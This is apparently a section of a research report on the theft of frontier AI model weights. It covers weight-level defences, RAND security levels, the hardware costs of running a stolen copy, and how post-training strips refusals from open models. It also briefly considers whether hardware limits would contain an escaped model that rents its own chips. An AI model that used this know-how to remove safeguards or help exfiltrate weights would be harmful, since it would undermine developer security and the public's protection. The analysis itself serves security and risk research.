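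If heavy compression sets a stolen model's abilities back by a few months, the thief might as well have downloaded an open model. A careful thief would therefore probably compress the weights less and accept a slower transfer.

The same researchers tried three defences that work on the weights themselves:

- **Making weights harder to compress.** They trained a small model so that its weights looked more random. This raised the cost of compression by only 3% to 10%, so a two-day transfer would take a few hours longer at most.
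- **Changing the weights at intervals.** The developer can rearrange the weights in ways that leave the model's answers the same, so that pieces copied on different days don't fit together. The researchers showed that an attacker could realign the pieces. In their tests this was cheap for a single layer of the model and much harder for the whole model.
- **Forensic watermarks.** The developer hides a short message in the weights that records when and where that copy was in use. Adding it to one layer took a tenth of a second on one chip. The message was still readable without errors after further training on 1.2 million tokens, but the researchers didn't test whether someone could remove it on purpose.

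The researchers favour the watermark because it is cheap and it works. It can't prevent theft, though, and it helps only if investigators obtain the stolen copy, which could happen if someone leaks the weights online or a company sells access to them. A watermark is unlikely to expose a government that keeps its copy secret.

### The RAND security levels

RAND's 2024 report gave developers and governments a common scale for weight protection. The scale has five security levels, each matched to a type of attacker that a system at that level could probably keep out.

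| Level | Attackers that the protection can probably stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts |
| SL3 | Cybercrime groups and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by the most capable hacking organisations, such as the leading states' intelligence services |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the very best of those organisations |

To build the scale, RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff from leading AI companies and six government specialists in information security. Irregular, a testing company whose chief executive co-wrote RAND's report, counts 38 distinct ways of attacking weights in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. The experts estimated how feasible each attack was for each type of attacker. Some of them disagreed strongly, and RAND roughly averaged their answers. RAND describes the types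 of attacker as points on a continuum, so a system rated just below SL3 may differ little from one rated just above it.

RAND's scale measures how well weights are protected against theft, not how much harm a stolen model would do. RAND therefore leaves out published models, since guarding one copy is pointless when anyone can download another.

### How well the leading developers are protected

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security assessments had placed Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below SL3. Reuters could not independently verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*.

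Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully" at SL3 and well short of what they would need against China. According to Free Press Journal (2026), Rosen thinks better security would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and letting fewer employees see sensitive information. These measures would slow research. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thinks the government should require the companies to do much more. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed that countering states would take more investment, and that OpenAI said it used several layers of protection, including AI tools.

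The rating fits Anthropic's public statements. In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, Anthropic said it aimed to protect its stronger models against most criminals, activists and corporate spies. It called this ASL-3, its own standard, which is separate from RAND's SL3 and also covers filters on dangerous requests. The aim did not extend to state programmes that specifically target Anthropic, about ten non-state groups with comparable resources, or sophisticated insiders.

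Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider broadly, as anyone who has lasting access to the systems that process weights or who can ask for temporary access. The definition doesn't require special skill, so it seems to cover employees whose ordinary work gives them this access. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, so by Anthropic's own account, its protections seem to fall slightly below that level.

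Anthropic's August risk report still did not claim protection against states with novel methods or sophisticated insiders, according to ai.rud.is. The company added that no leading AI developer could yet stop such attackers. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gave a slightly more favourable estimate. It placed most leading developers between SL2 and SL3 and suggested that a few might be starting on SL4, though the speaker made clear that this was a personal guess.

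Anthropic lists ten main controls. Some make copying harder, such as limits on outgoing traffic and a block on writing weights to storage outside the company's control. A second employee has to approve requests for access to weights, and staff with special privileges must log in again every hour, on approved devices and with physical security keys. The rest include running only approved software, separating networks and searching activity logs for anomalies. The list is sensible, but readers can't tell how well the controls work because Anthropic removed its caveats on six of the ten from the public version of the August report, without saying which six.

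Anthropic has put much more effort into security since April 2026, after concluding that its exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because Mythos was good enough to attract well-resourced attackers. It temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new product features. Its computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default, and fewer people and programs have standing access to weights. The Israeli news site ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) reports that the company also said it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and moved dozens of staff to security.

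A lower rating means that a capable state could probably take the weights if it tried hard enough. Whether any state has tried depends on how much the weights are worth to it.

### Whether closing other routes makes theft more attractive

Anthropic expects the threat to its weights to grow. It gives several reasons in the August report, as described by ai.rud.is. New computing power keeps coming online at providers with varying security, giving attackers more places to try. Models are also improving faster than defences. And developers are closing off easier ways to get at a model's abilities by checking customers' identities, limiting the option to have no records kept, and making distillation harder. These measures make it harder to use a closed model without safeguards, so stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

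The reasoning is plausible, but it leaves out the free alternative. An attacker would compare a stolen model with whatever else is available:

gain from theft = value of the stolen model − value of the best alternative − cost of the theft.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a stolen model is worth 100 to an attacker before costs, access through fake accounts is worth 90, and the best open model is worth 70. Theft adds 10 over the next best option. If the developer tightens its checks until fake accounts are worth only 75, theft adds 25. If fake accounts fall to 40, theft adds only 30, because the attacker would switch to the open model. Open models therefore limit how much closing other routes can raise the incentive to steal.

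That limit depends on how good open models are. If losing distillation slowed them until the best one was worth only 60, the gain from theft would rise to 40. So Anthropic's argument is stronger over the long run than over the next few months, because open models would take time to fall behind.

So far the routes are only partly closed. Anthropic hides much of its models' reasoning from distillers by showing summaries instead. Test models that it trained on such answers gained clearly less skill in coding and hacking than before, though the results for biology were mixed. As of the August report, Anthropic had applied these defences only to Fable 5, and it described them as "not yet highly robust" against attempts to get around them. The large-scale copying in the summer of 2026 that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba and Moonshot also suggests that accounts were still a workable route.

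In September 2026, Anthropic judged that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had hacking ability in the same class as its own Mythos (Ahmed, 2026, *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*). If that judgement is right, a criminal who wanted Mythos Preview for hacking would have had little reason to steal it by the autumn. Some researchers had already doubted Mythos's advantage when Anthropic announced it in April. Fortune (2026) reported their view that smaller, openly available models might already be able to do much of the same work.

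But the company has built stronger models since April, and a thief would target those. The value of any one set of weights falls as open models catch up, while the newest weights keep a lead. Anthropic's argument therefore applies best to attackers who need the strongest model available and can steal its successor too. These attackers are mostly governments, which the company's defences aren't built to stop.

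Governments could also steal the methods instead of the model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's scale to cover research know-how and found it much harder to protect than weights, because it is spread across code, documents and people's heads. It can leak in a conversation, which limits on outgoing traffic can't prevent. The know-how is also very valuable, since better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A state with strong AI companies may therefore prefer the know-how, while a state without the researchers to use it would gain more from the weights.

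Intelligence services gained a new reason to want the weights in December 2026. On 2 December the US National Security Agency said that undisclosed discoveries by AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, although US officials added that the risk was neither immediate nor widespread. A spy agency that stole the model behind such a discovery could try to reproduce the discovery with it. Open models were still well behind in mathematics in the summer of 2026, so downloading one would probably be a poor substitute.

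## The computing power needed to run a copy

Model weights, whether stolen or downloaded, are useless without enough chips to run the model. For Kimi K3, the smallest practical installation rents for a little under $2,000 a day. Many criminal groups could afford that, but it supports only a handful of agents. An attacker who wants to run thousands needs a data centre.

### Why a laptop is not enough

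K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, with most of its weights divided into 896 groups called experts, of which it uses only 16 for each token. According to *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud for Multi-Node 2.8T Inference* (2026), by the cloud company Hyperstack, the model uses only about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights for each token, but the selection changes from token to token, so the hardware needs ready access to all of them.

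A laptop with a large drive could store the weights, but it would take about ten seconds to read the 104 billion needed for each token. At 4 bits per weight, those take up 52 gigabytes, and a fast laptop drive reads perhaps five gigabytes a second. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tests AI hardware, reports in its article *Kimi K3* (2026) that the median step in recordings of AI agents doing programming work produced 444 tokens. The laptop would need over an hour for one such step.

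Accelerators, the specialised chips that run large models, hold the weights in much faster memory. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), by the makers of vLLM, a free program for running models, reports 111 tokens a second for a single user on eight Nvidia GB300 chips. At that speed the same step takes four seconds.

### The memory arithmetic for Kimi K3

K3 would fill 2.8 terabytes at 8 bits per weight and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. Moonshot published the weights mostly at 4 bits, but Hyperstack measured the file at 1.56 terabytes. Most of the extra comes from parts that Moonshot kept at higher precision. SemiAnalysis' model page *Kimi K3* lists these parts, which include the attention layers.

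Storing weights at 4 bits usually makes a model somewhat less capable. Moonshot reduced this effect in K3 by simulating 4-bit weights throughout post-training, so that the model learned to work with them. A thief who stole a model without such training would have to choose between using twice as much hardware and running a somewhat weaker model.

Dividing 1.56 terabytes by the memory of one chip gives the minimum number of chips needed to hold K3. Working installations need more, partly because chips usually come in machines of eight. The usual way of splitting K3 across chips also divides its 96 attention heads (units that work in parallel) evenly among them, which in practice means using 8, 16 or 32 chips. The rental costs below are based on the on-demand rates listed in Nebius' *AI Cloud pricing* in late November 2026.

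| Nvidia chip | Memory per chip | Chips needed to hold the file | Chips in a working installation | Rent per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 268 GB | 6 | 8 | $1,824 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 12 | 16 | $2,074 |
| B200 | 180 GB | 9 | 16 | $3,264 |
| H100 | 85 GB | 19 | 32 | $3,456 |

The smallest of these installations has eight B300s, and vLLM's developers say that K3 barely fits on it. An 8-bit version would need at least 11 B300s, which in practice means 16. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) recommends 64 or more accelerators with very fast connections between them, because larger groups of chips run the model more efficiently. Renting 64 chips at Nebius's B300 rate costs $14,592 a day.

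Prices vary a lot with the seller and the rental terms. Verda, another cloud company, charged $11.69 an hour for a B300 in July, compared with $9.50 at Nebius in November. Nebius also offers B300s to customers who accept that it may take the machines back at any time, at prices that start at $0.99 an hour and move with demand. On similar terms, Hyperstack ran K3 on 32 H100s for $64 an hour, or $1,536 a day.

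Anthropic and OpenAI don't publish the sizes of their strongest models, so K3 is only a proxy for them. A thief would find out after the theft how much hardware the stolen model needs.

### How many agents one installation serves

Each agent needs its own memory. As the model works through a conversation, it saves intermediate results so that it doesn't have to reread everything at each step, and this cache grows with the conversation. Once K3's weights are loaded, eight B300s have room to cache results for about 3.25 million tokens. SemiAnalysis found that the machine's total throughput stopped rising when more than eight agents worked at once. Beyond eight, the agents' saved results displaced one another from memory, and the machine could reuse less than 10% of its earlier work, when up to 95% should have been reusable.

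Processing speed sets another limit. If C chips each process R tokens a second, and each agent takes T seconds over a step that involves L tokens, the installation can keep up with

N = C × R × T ÷ L

agents. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* (2026) measured R at 6,083 tokens a second, with each agent receiving 50 tokens a second. That figure counts input as well as output, and agents have far more input. The median step in the recordings had 142,000 tokens of input, so L is about 142,400.

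The time per step is a guess. Writing 444 tokens at 50 a second takes about nine seconds, and an agent usually also waits for programs to run or web pages to load. The estimates below assume that a step takes 9 to 20 seconds, that the median step is typical, that all the agents work around the clock, and that a chip does as much work in a large installation as in a small one.

| Installation | Agents served at once | Rent per day | Rent per agent per day |
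|---|---|---|---|
| 8 B300s | 3 to 7 | $1,824 | About $260 to $600 |
| 64 B300s | 25 to 55 | $14,592 | About $270 to $580 |

The larger installation would probably do somewhat better. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3* (2026) found that GB300 chips, which Nvidia sells in racks of 72, each process about a third more tokens than B300s. Older chips do worse. Hyperstack's 32 H100s could cache only 140,352 tokens, slightly less than the median agent's input for one step. Hyperstack had left some memory free that could have enlarged the cache, but such an installation is still a poor way to run many agents.

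Running a private copy saves an attacker little money. Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens of input, $0.30 per million for cached input, and $15 per million tokens of output. Moonshot says that more than 90% of input is cached in coding work. At 90%, one agent working at the pace assumed above would cost roughly $380 to $840 a day. A rented installation is about 30% cheaper, but only while it stays busy. The main reasons to run a copy are privacy and control over the model's refusals.

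People who use K3 can get help running it that a thief would lack. By 30 July 2026, seven companies were selling access to K3, so its users didn't need their own hardware. These companies would be very unlikely to host a stolen Claude. vLLM's developers also saw K3's design before its release and wrote code specially for it. Another group trained a small companion model that predicts several tokens ahead for K3 to check, which tripled the speed for a single user. A thief would have to steal the equivalent software or write it for an unfamiliar design. A government with good engineers could do this, but until it did, each agent on the stolen model would probably cost more to run.

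### What a weaker model costs

AISI's hacking tests also show how much cheaper a weaker model can be. The table pairs each open model with the closed model it roughly matched on the short tasks. The first price is for a run of 100 million tokens on the simulated network attack. The second is the average for the short tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Pair | Model | 100-million-token run | Cost per solved task |
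|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GLM-5.2 | $46 | $6.12 |
| 1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | $85 | $15.17 |
| 2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | $1.19 | $0.28 |
| 2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | $85 | $12.50 |

These are the developers' advertised prices. AISI ran the open models through other providers, so its computing costs may have differed. A thief would pay for chips instead of Anthropic's price, so the running costs of a stolen Claude and an open model may differ by less than the advertised prices do.

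An attacker who can retry after a failure cares about the average cost per success, which is c ÷ p if each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p. V4 Pro's run costs about 1/71 as much as Opus's, so V4 Pro costs less per success for any attack at which it succeeds more than 1/71 as often. If V4 Pro succeeded 2% of the time and Opus 60%, a success would cost about $60 with V4 Pro and $142 with Opus. GLM-5.2 has a much smaller price advantage, so it would need to succeed more than half as often as Opus to cost less per success.

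This favours weak models for attacks on many poorly defended targets, where a failed run loses only the money spent on it. An attacker who has to break into one particular, well-defended network also risks raising an alarm with each failure. At a 2% success rate, the attacker needs 50 attempts on average. If each has a 5% chance of alerting the defenders, the chance of making 50 attempts unnoticed is about 8%.

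Running a model more times also doesn't help if it can't do the task at all. K3 never completed a browser exploit in the government tests, so an attacker who needed one in July 2026 would probably not have got it from K3, however many times they ran it. They would have wanted access to a stronger model, stolen or otherwise.

### States, criminal groups and lone users

A state intelligence service can easily afford this hardware. Renting Moonshot's recommended 64 chips for a year costs about $5.3 million at Nebius's rate, and many governments have access to their own data centres, where no outside host can see what they are running.

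Renting eight B300s for a year would cost a criminal group about $670,000. A successful ransomware gang could pay that, though it would also need people who can keep the system running. It could also use someone else's account. Google investigators saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day on hijacked AI accounts, enough to rent more than 50 machines with eight B300s each for a day.

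A lone user could rent the eight-chip machine for $76 an hour, and setup can be quick. Hyperstack, which does this professionally, downloaded K3 in about half an hour, and its copy was answering questions 11 minutes after the software started. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, from the newsletter of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, says the model is mainly within reach of organisations with large infrastructure, but some developers report running it on clusters of consumer graphics cards. Most lone users would do better to run a smaller model, or to pay a host for K3 and accept that the host can see their requests.

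These differences support the claim by Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, that the largest open models need so much computing power and expertise that the risk of misuse is concentrated among well-resourced actors. Some of the contributors work for Z.ai, which has an interest in this conclusion. The claim seems right for private copies of K3 but is less reassuring about smaller models, and "well-resourced" in this case includes anyone who can spend a few thousand dollars or hijack a company's account.

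### US chip controls

The United States also tries to limit who gets the chips. Since 2023, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced AI chips to companies headquartered in China, even when the chips go to another country. The Commerce Department's export control office, BIS (2026), restated this rule in guidance dated 31 May. Quartz (2026) reports that the guidance followed questions about whether Chinese AI companies had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to obtain Nvidia's Blackwell chips without licences. The Blackwell generation includes the B200 and B300.

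These requirements applied to companies that received chips, so Chinese developers could still rent chips that other firms owned abroad. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for some chips going to China, with screening of remote users. A broader rule took effect on 19 November. It requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

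The rule will probably do little to stop someone from running a single stolen copy. One machine with eight chips would hardly count as significant computing power, and a Chinese intelligence service could use chips already in the country. The rule also targets Chinese companies, so it doesn't apply to criminals elsewhere.

Computing power matters more for developers that serve large numbers of customers or train new models. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled K3 because demand had exceeded its computing power. According to unnamed sources in *The Business Times*, Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses access to overseas chips entirely. That would slow the development of open models and make stolen American weights more valuable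 to a Chinese company, but the company would also have fewer chips to run them on.

### Whether size contains a stolen or escaped model

Some people think hardware will keep large models contained even after a copy gets out. The copy would need several linked, expensive machines, which are much easier to notice than a program hidden on an ordinary computer. Someone would also have to pay for them. An escaped model trying to pay for its own hardware would compete for chips with richer companies, many of which would be running the same model or a better one.

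The market in 2026 gave this argument some support. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found that on-demand rentals of every type of AI chip were sold out early in the year. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that Nebius raised its prices by 17% to 21% on 1 October. Rental prices had already risen 160% for H200s and 120% for B200s since January, according to figures from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

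But the shortage affected honest customers too, and it shows that many thousands of machines were in use. An order for eight chips is ordinary business for a cloud company. Verda rents out clusters of up to 144 linked chips by the hour, with no minimum period. The largest has more than twice as many chips as Moonshot's recommended installation. A host that doesn't inspect what its customers run may have no way to tell a stolen model from a legitimate one. Thieves who use hijacked accounts don't pay for the chips, though the owner may notice when the bill arrives.

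Hardware scarcity limits the number of agents more than it prevents the first copy from running. If a machine with eight B300s runs seven agents, 10,000 agents would need more than 1,400 machines and cost about $2.6 million a day. Few criminals could pay that, and stealing that much computing power would be hard to hide for long. *Agent swarms built on open-weight models* covers how agents might find hardware for themselves.

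An attacker will also be able to run more agents on the same budget over time. A B300 already processes about 50% more K3 tokens than a B200, and Moonshot's efficiency gains mean that later models should be more capable for the same computing power. Smaller models are improving too, so an attacker may soon be able to run one as capable as K3 on hardware that attracts no attention.

Defenders benefit from the same progress. A small model with K3's abilities would be less useful to an attacker if stronger models had already searched the target software for flaws and its owners had fixed what they found. So the protection that a model's size gives is temporary, and its value depends on how many flaws defenders find and fix before capable models become cheap to run.

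## What post-training adds to an open-weight model

People who download an open model can train it further. If that made it as capable as the best closed models, attackers would have little reason to steal closed models' weights. So far, further training has removed refusals almost completely and improved some narrow skills a good deal, but it has added much less to the general ability of finished models. It is also getting easier, because AI agents can now do some of the work.

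### Training on examples

Post-training usually starts with examples, a stage that researchers call supervised fine-tuning. The developer collects questions with good answers and adjusts the weights so that each answer becomes more likely. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and training reduces

loss = −log P(answer | question).

Suppose an answer has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The answer has a probability of 0.36 and a loss of 1.02. If training raises the three probabilities to 0.6, 0.85 and 0.95, the answer's probability rises to 0.48 and its loss falls to 0.72. After training on thousands of examples, the model answers similar questions in a similar way.

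Post-training helps partly by teaching the model to use what it already knows. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models, with 1.7 to 4 billion weights, on seven benchmarks ranging from school mathematics to creative writing. Straight after pre-training, the models averaged 7.5%, partly because they often failed to answer in the required format. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised the average to 18.1% without further training. The developers' own post-trained versions averaged 51.1%.

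Training a model to imitate good answers requires a source for them, such as human experts or a stronger model, as in the distillation campaigns against Claude. A model trained only this way will struggle to get much better than its teacher.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score attempts, such as software that checks whether a program works. Its aim is to raise the expected reward,

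J(θ) = E[R(y)],

where θ stands for the model's weights, y for an attempt that the model produces with those weights, and R(y) for the attempt's score. E means the average over all the attempts the model might make. If a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, J is simply the model's success rate.

The algorithm can't examine every possible attempt, so it takes a sample of N attempts and changes the weights by the basic policy-gradient update:

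θ ← θ + η × (1/N) × Σ (Rᵢ − b) ∇ log π(yᵢ).

Here π(yᵢ) is the probability the model gave to attempt i, and ∇ log π(yᵢ) is the direction to move the weights to make that attempt more likely. The number η sets the step size. The baseline b is usually the average score, so the update makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely.

For example, suppose a model attempts a task eight times and succeeds twice. If a success scores 1 and a failure scores 0, the average score is 0.25, which serves as the baseline. Each success then gets a multiplier of 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, and each failure gets 0 − 0.25 = −0.25. The update changes the model's weights to make what it did in the two successes more likely and what it did in the six failures less likely. Without the baseline, the failures would not affect the update, and updates would be noisier, though on average they would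 point the same way.

Suppose a very simple model chooses between two approaches. One always works, and the model picks it 25% of the time. A single number x controls the choice, and the probability of picking the working approach is 1 / (1 + e^−x). With η set to 1, one update from the eight attempts raises that probability from 25% to about 29%. If the model picks the working approach in later rounds as often as its probability predicts, the probability passes 75% after ten rounds. A real model has billions of weights and developers use more elaborate updates, but the principle is the same.

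The update also shows where reinforcement learning fails. If all eight attempts fail, the average is zero and every attempt gets a weight of zero, so the model learns nothing. If the model succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^8.

If a model has probability p of completing a task on each attempt, its chance of at least one success in eight independent attempts is 90% when p is 25%, about 8% when p is 1%, and 0.8% when p is 0.1%. Reinforcement learning therefore works best on tasks the model already completes some of the time. Developers can set easier tasks first or give credit for partial progress, but someone has to design those tasks and scores.

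### Weakening refusals

Because most refusals come from post-training, removing them takes much less work than building a model. The UK AI Security Institute, in *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, says that minutes of training on a few dozen examples can undo the protections that developers add in post-training.

The largest systematic test of tampering, *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), covered 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights. The researchers tried nine kinds of tampering on each model, with 40 settings for each kind. They scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to how fully and convincingly the model complied, and counted only results where the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge and reasoning test. For every model, at least one kind of tampering raised the harmful-request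 score above 0.74. The 21 models included five versions of a Llama model that other researchers had trained to resist misuse.

When Hossain's team dropped the limit on how much ability a model could lose, some models scored even higher on the same measure of harmfulness but had become too weak to be of much practical help. So a careless attacker can damage the model, but the results show that a patient one can avoid this. A high score means only that the model gives detailed answers, and is little evidence that someone could carry them out.

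Larger models have lost their refusals too. OpenAI tested its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b before publishing it in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that further training brought the model's refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero, while its ability on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, held up. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues noted in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that people had already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Most attackers could therefore download a model that others have already modified.

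A thief might have to remove a stolen model's refusals without help, but this would probably not be hard. There is no public evidence that the refusals trained into closed models are much harder to remove than those in open ones. Refusals therefore give neither the thief nor the downloader much of an advantage.

### Teaching a specialised skill

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI also tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good reinforcement learning software and perhaps millions of dollars to spend on computing. Such an attacker could do a lot of extra post-training but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training system, which few real attackers could match.

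Biology scores rose substantially on several tests, partly because the retraining removed refusals. The released model scored zero on one test about biological threats because it declined to answer. The retrained model beat OpenAI's estimate for human experts on that test but was worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. On four tests from SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, it did about as well on average as o3, a closed model that OpenAI had released in April 2025. It scored about 3 to 5 points more than DeepSeek R1, then a leading open model.

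The training barely improved the model's hacking ability. Its gain on professional-level competition puzzles was small and within the margin of error. On simulated networks, neither the model nor o3 solved anything without hints. Several other methods of improving the model's performance added at most four percentage points each. The researchers estimated that it would take 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts would be practical when searching downloaded code for flaws, but not on a live network where someone might notice.

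The model failed at hacking mostly because it managed its time badly, made mistakes with its tools and gave up on promising approaches too early, rather than because it lacked hacking knowledge. It had already been trained extensively to work as an agent before the experiment, so few easy improvements were left.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concluded that even the adversarially trained versions did not reach the company's High capability level in either field. High means that a model significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. OpenAI had an interest in this result because it supported publishing the model, which the company was still deciding whether to do. The researchers listed reasons their training could have fallen short of the models' maximum capability, including small and uneven training data and simple tools. They also didn't give rival open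 models the same training, so the comparison probably overstates gpt-oss's relative capability.

The study is more than a year old, and its hacking result may not hold for newer models. In 2025, gpt-oss almost never succeeded on the hardest tasks, so it had few successes to learn from. Kimi K3 has at least one complete network attack to learn from, but it completed no browser exploits, so on those it had about as little to learn from as gpt-oss did.

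Specialised training can do very well on a small budget for simpler skills with clear scores. Rank and colleagues gave AI agents ten hours on one H100 chip, costing up to about $30, to improve a small model on a single benchmark. One agent trained Google's Gemma 3, a model with 4 billion weights, to call software tools correctly 89% of the time, compared with 67% for Google's own post-trained version. Another small model, SmolLM3, reached 91%, compared with 84% for the version from its developer, Hugging Face. Google and Hugging Face had trained their versions for a wide range of uses, while the agents trained theirs for one benchmark. An attacker who needs one narrow, repetitive skill is in a similar position to the agents.

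### Raising general ability

Post-training adds a lot to a raw model. The developers' post-trained versions of the four small models in PostTrainBench scored almost seven times as high as the raw versions. Similar training typically takes thousands of chip-hours. But anyone who downloads a leading open model gets one that has already been post-trained, with the easiest gains already made.

What a downloader can still add depends partly on pre-training, when models get most of their core knowledge. Ryan Greenblatt estimated that K3's pre-training was about eight months behind, which suggests that much of its lag comes from that stage. Extra post-training can make a model use its knowledge more reliably, but it is a slow way to add broad new knowledge. Wallace and colleagues thought that more pre-training on the right documents might improve dangerous skills beyond what reinforcement learning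 achieved, since many of those skills depend on knowledge of the world. For a model the size of K3, that extra pre-training would cost far more than fine-tuning.

A model can also look up what it doesn't know. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search the web more effectively than beginners, and that the same may be true of models. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

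The lack of reliable scores also limits post-training. In Rank's original tests, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the small models' average from 1.5% to 75.9% on tool use, where a program can check the answer. On creative writing, which another AI model judged, it raised the average only from 1.3% to 7.8%, while the official versions scored 70.2%. Training can also fail on hard tasks that have a reliable score, as Opus 4.6 got the small models to only 5% on competition mathematics. Long hacking operations and scientific research are hard and also lack quick, reliable scores, because many steps pass before anyone can tell whether an attempt succeeded.

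The cost of training rises quickly with the length of the tasks. Training a model on 500 tasks, with eight attempts at each and 20 passes through the whole set, takes 80,000 attempts. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per solved task on AISI's short tests, so at that rate the attempts alone would cost around $490,000. Attempts as long as AISI's simulated network attack, at $46 a run, would cost about $3.7 million. An attacker with their own chips might pay less, but they would also have to pay for updating the weights, which takes more memory than running the model, so the eight-chip machine that can barely hold K3 would not be enough.

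Post-training can probably close most of the lag in a narrow skill that software can score, but much less of it in long and varied work. Government testers found that open models trailed furthest on long attacks, where post-training seems to help least. The gpt-oss study offers one rough measure. Post-training with OpenAI's methods and a budget in the millions left the model at or slightly below the level of a closed model about four months older, and hardly changed its hacking scores.

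A thief can post-train the stolen model too. If the stolen model completes a task one time in ten and the open model one time in a thousand, the stolen model has a 57% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts, while the open model's chance is less than 1%. The same training budget could then increase the thief's lead on the hardest tasks. On easier tasks, where the stolen model already succeeds almost every time, the open model has more room to improve, so the gap should shrink.

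### AI agents that train other models

Until recently, post-training required expertise, which limited what most downloaders could achieve. PostTrainBench measures how much of this work AI agents can do. Each agent gets a base model, a target benchmark, internet access, one H100 GPU and ten hours, but no starter code or training data. The agent repeats the task for all 28 combinations of four models and seven benchmarks.

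In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Gemma 3 on a programming test, where Gemma initially scored 0%. Claude collected about 200,000 examples, but its first training attempt ran out of time. It then cut the data to 20,000 examples, which raised Gemma's score to 28.7%, and a further attempt with 30,000 raised it to 37.3%. The run took a little over nine hours and cost $4.62 in API fees, plus chip rental. The official versions of the four models averaged 71.5% on this test.

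Agents improved quickly in the months before the benchmark came out. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, averaged 9.9% across all tests. Opus 4.5 reached 17.1% two months later, and Opus 4.6 led the original rankings with 23.2%, still less than half the score of the official models.

An updated version of the benchmark followed in July 2026, with stricter protection against cheating. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (Gao, Yu et al., 2026) compares the benchmark's published results with the paper's own tests of several agents.

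| Agent that did the post-training | Average score of the models it trained | Source of the result |
|---|---|---|
| None (raw models) | 7.5 | Reference |
| Qwen3.6, 35 billion weights | 13.1 | Gao and colleagues |
| GPT-5.5 | 27.8 | Gao and colleagues |
| GLM-5.2 | 29.5 | Gao and colleagues |
| Qwen3.6 after extra training as a model trainer | 30.0 | Gao and colleagues |
| Kimi K3 | 32.0 | Published results |
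| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.8 | Published results |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 36.4 | Gao and colleagues |
| None (developers' own post-trained versions) | 51.1 | Reference |

Small differences in these scores mean little. Gao's team used a less powerful chip than the official tests but gave its agents extra instructions and data that was already downloaded. In 10 of its 28 runs, DeepSeek's agent also had a larger model teach the small one, which the rules allow. Still, open-weight agents were clearly close to the closed ones at this work, so someone who wants an AI agent to post-train a small model gains little by stealing a closed model's weights.

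Gao's main experiment was to teach an open-weight Qwen model to do post-training. The team built 281 practice tasks, most of them from published research, and recorded stronger models working through them. They kept 324 good sessions and trained the Qwen model on them. Its score rose from 13.1 to 30.0, about level with GLM-5.2, although the models it learned from were weaker than GLM-5.2. At 8 bits per weight, the Qwen model takes up about 35 gigabytes, so it fits easily on one H100 and a lone user could run it.

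The Qwen model improved the model it was training in 11 of the 28 combinations before its extra training, and in 26 afterwards. It remained weak on competition mathematics, because few of the recorded sessions on hard mathematics had produced any improvement to learn from. The team did not try having the model train a better version of itself. *Agent swarms built on open-weight models* returns to that possibility.

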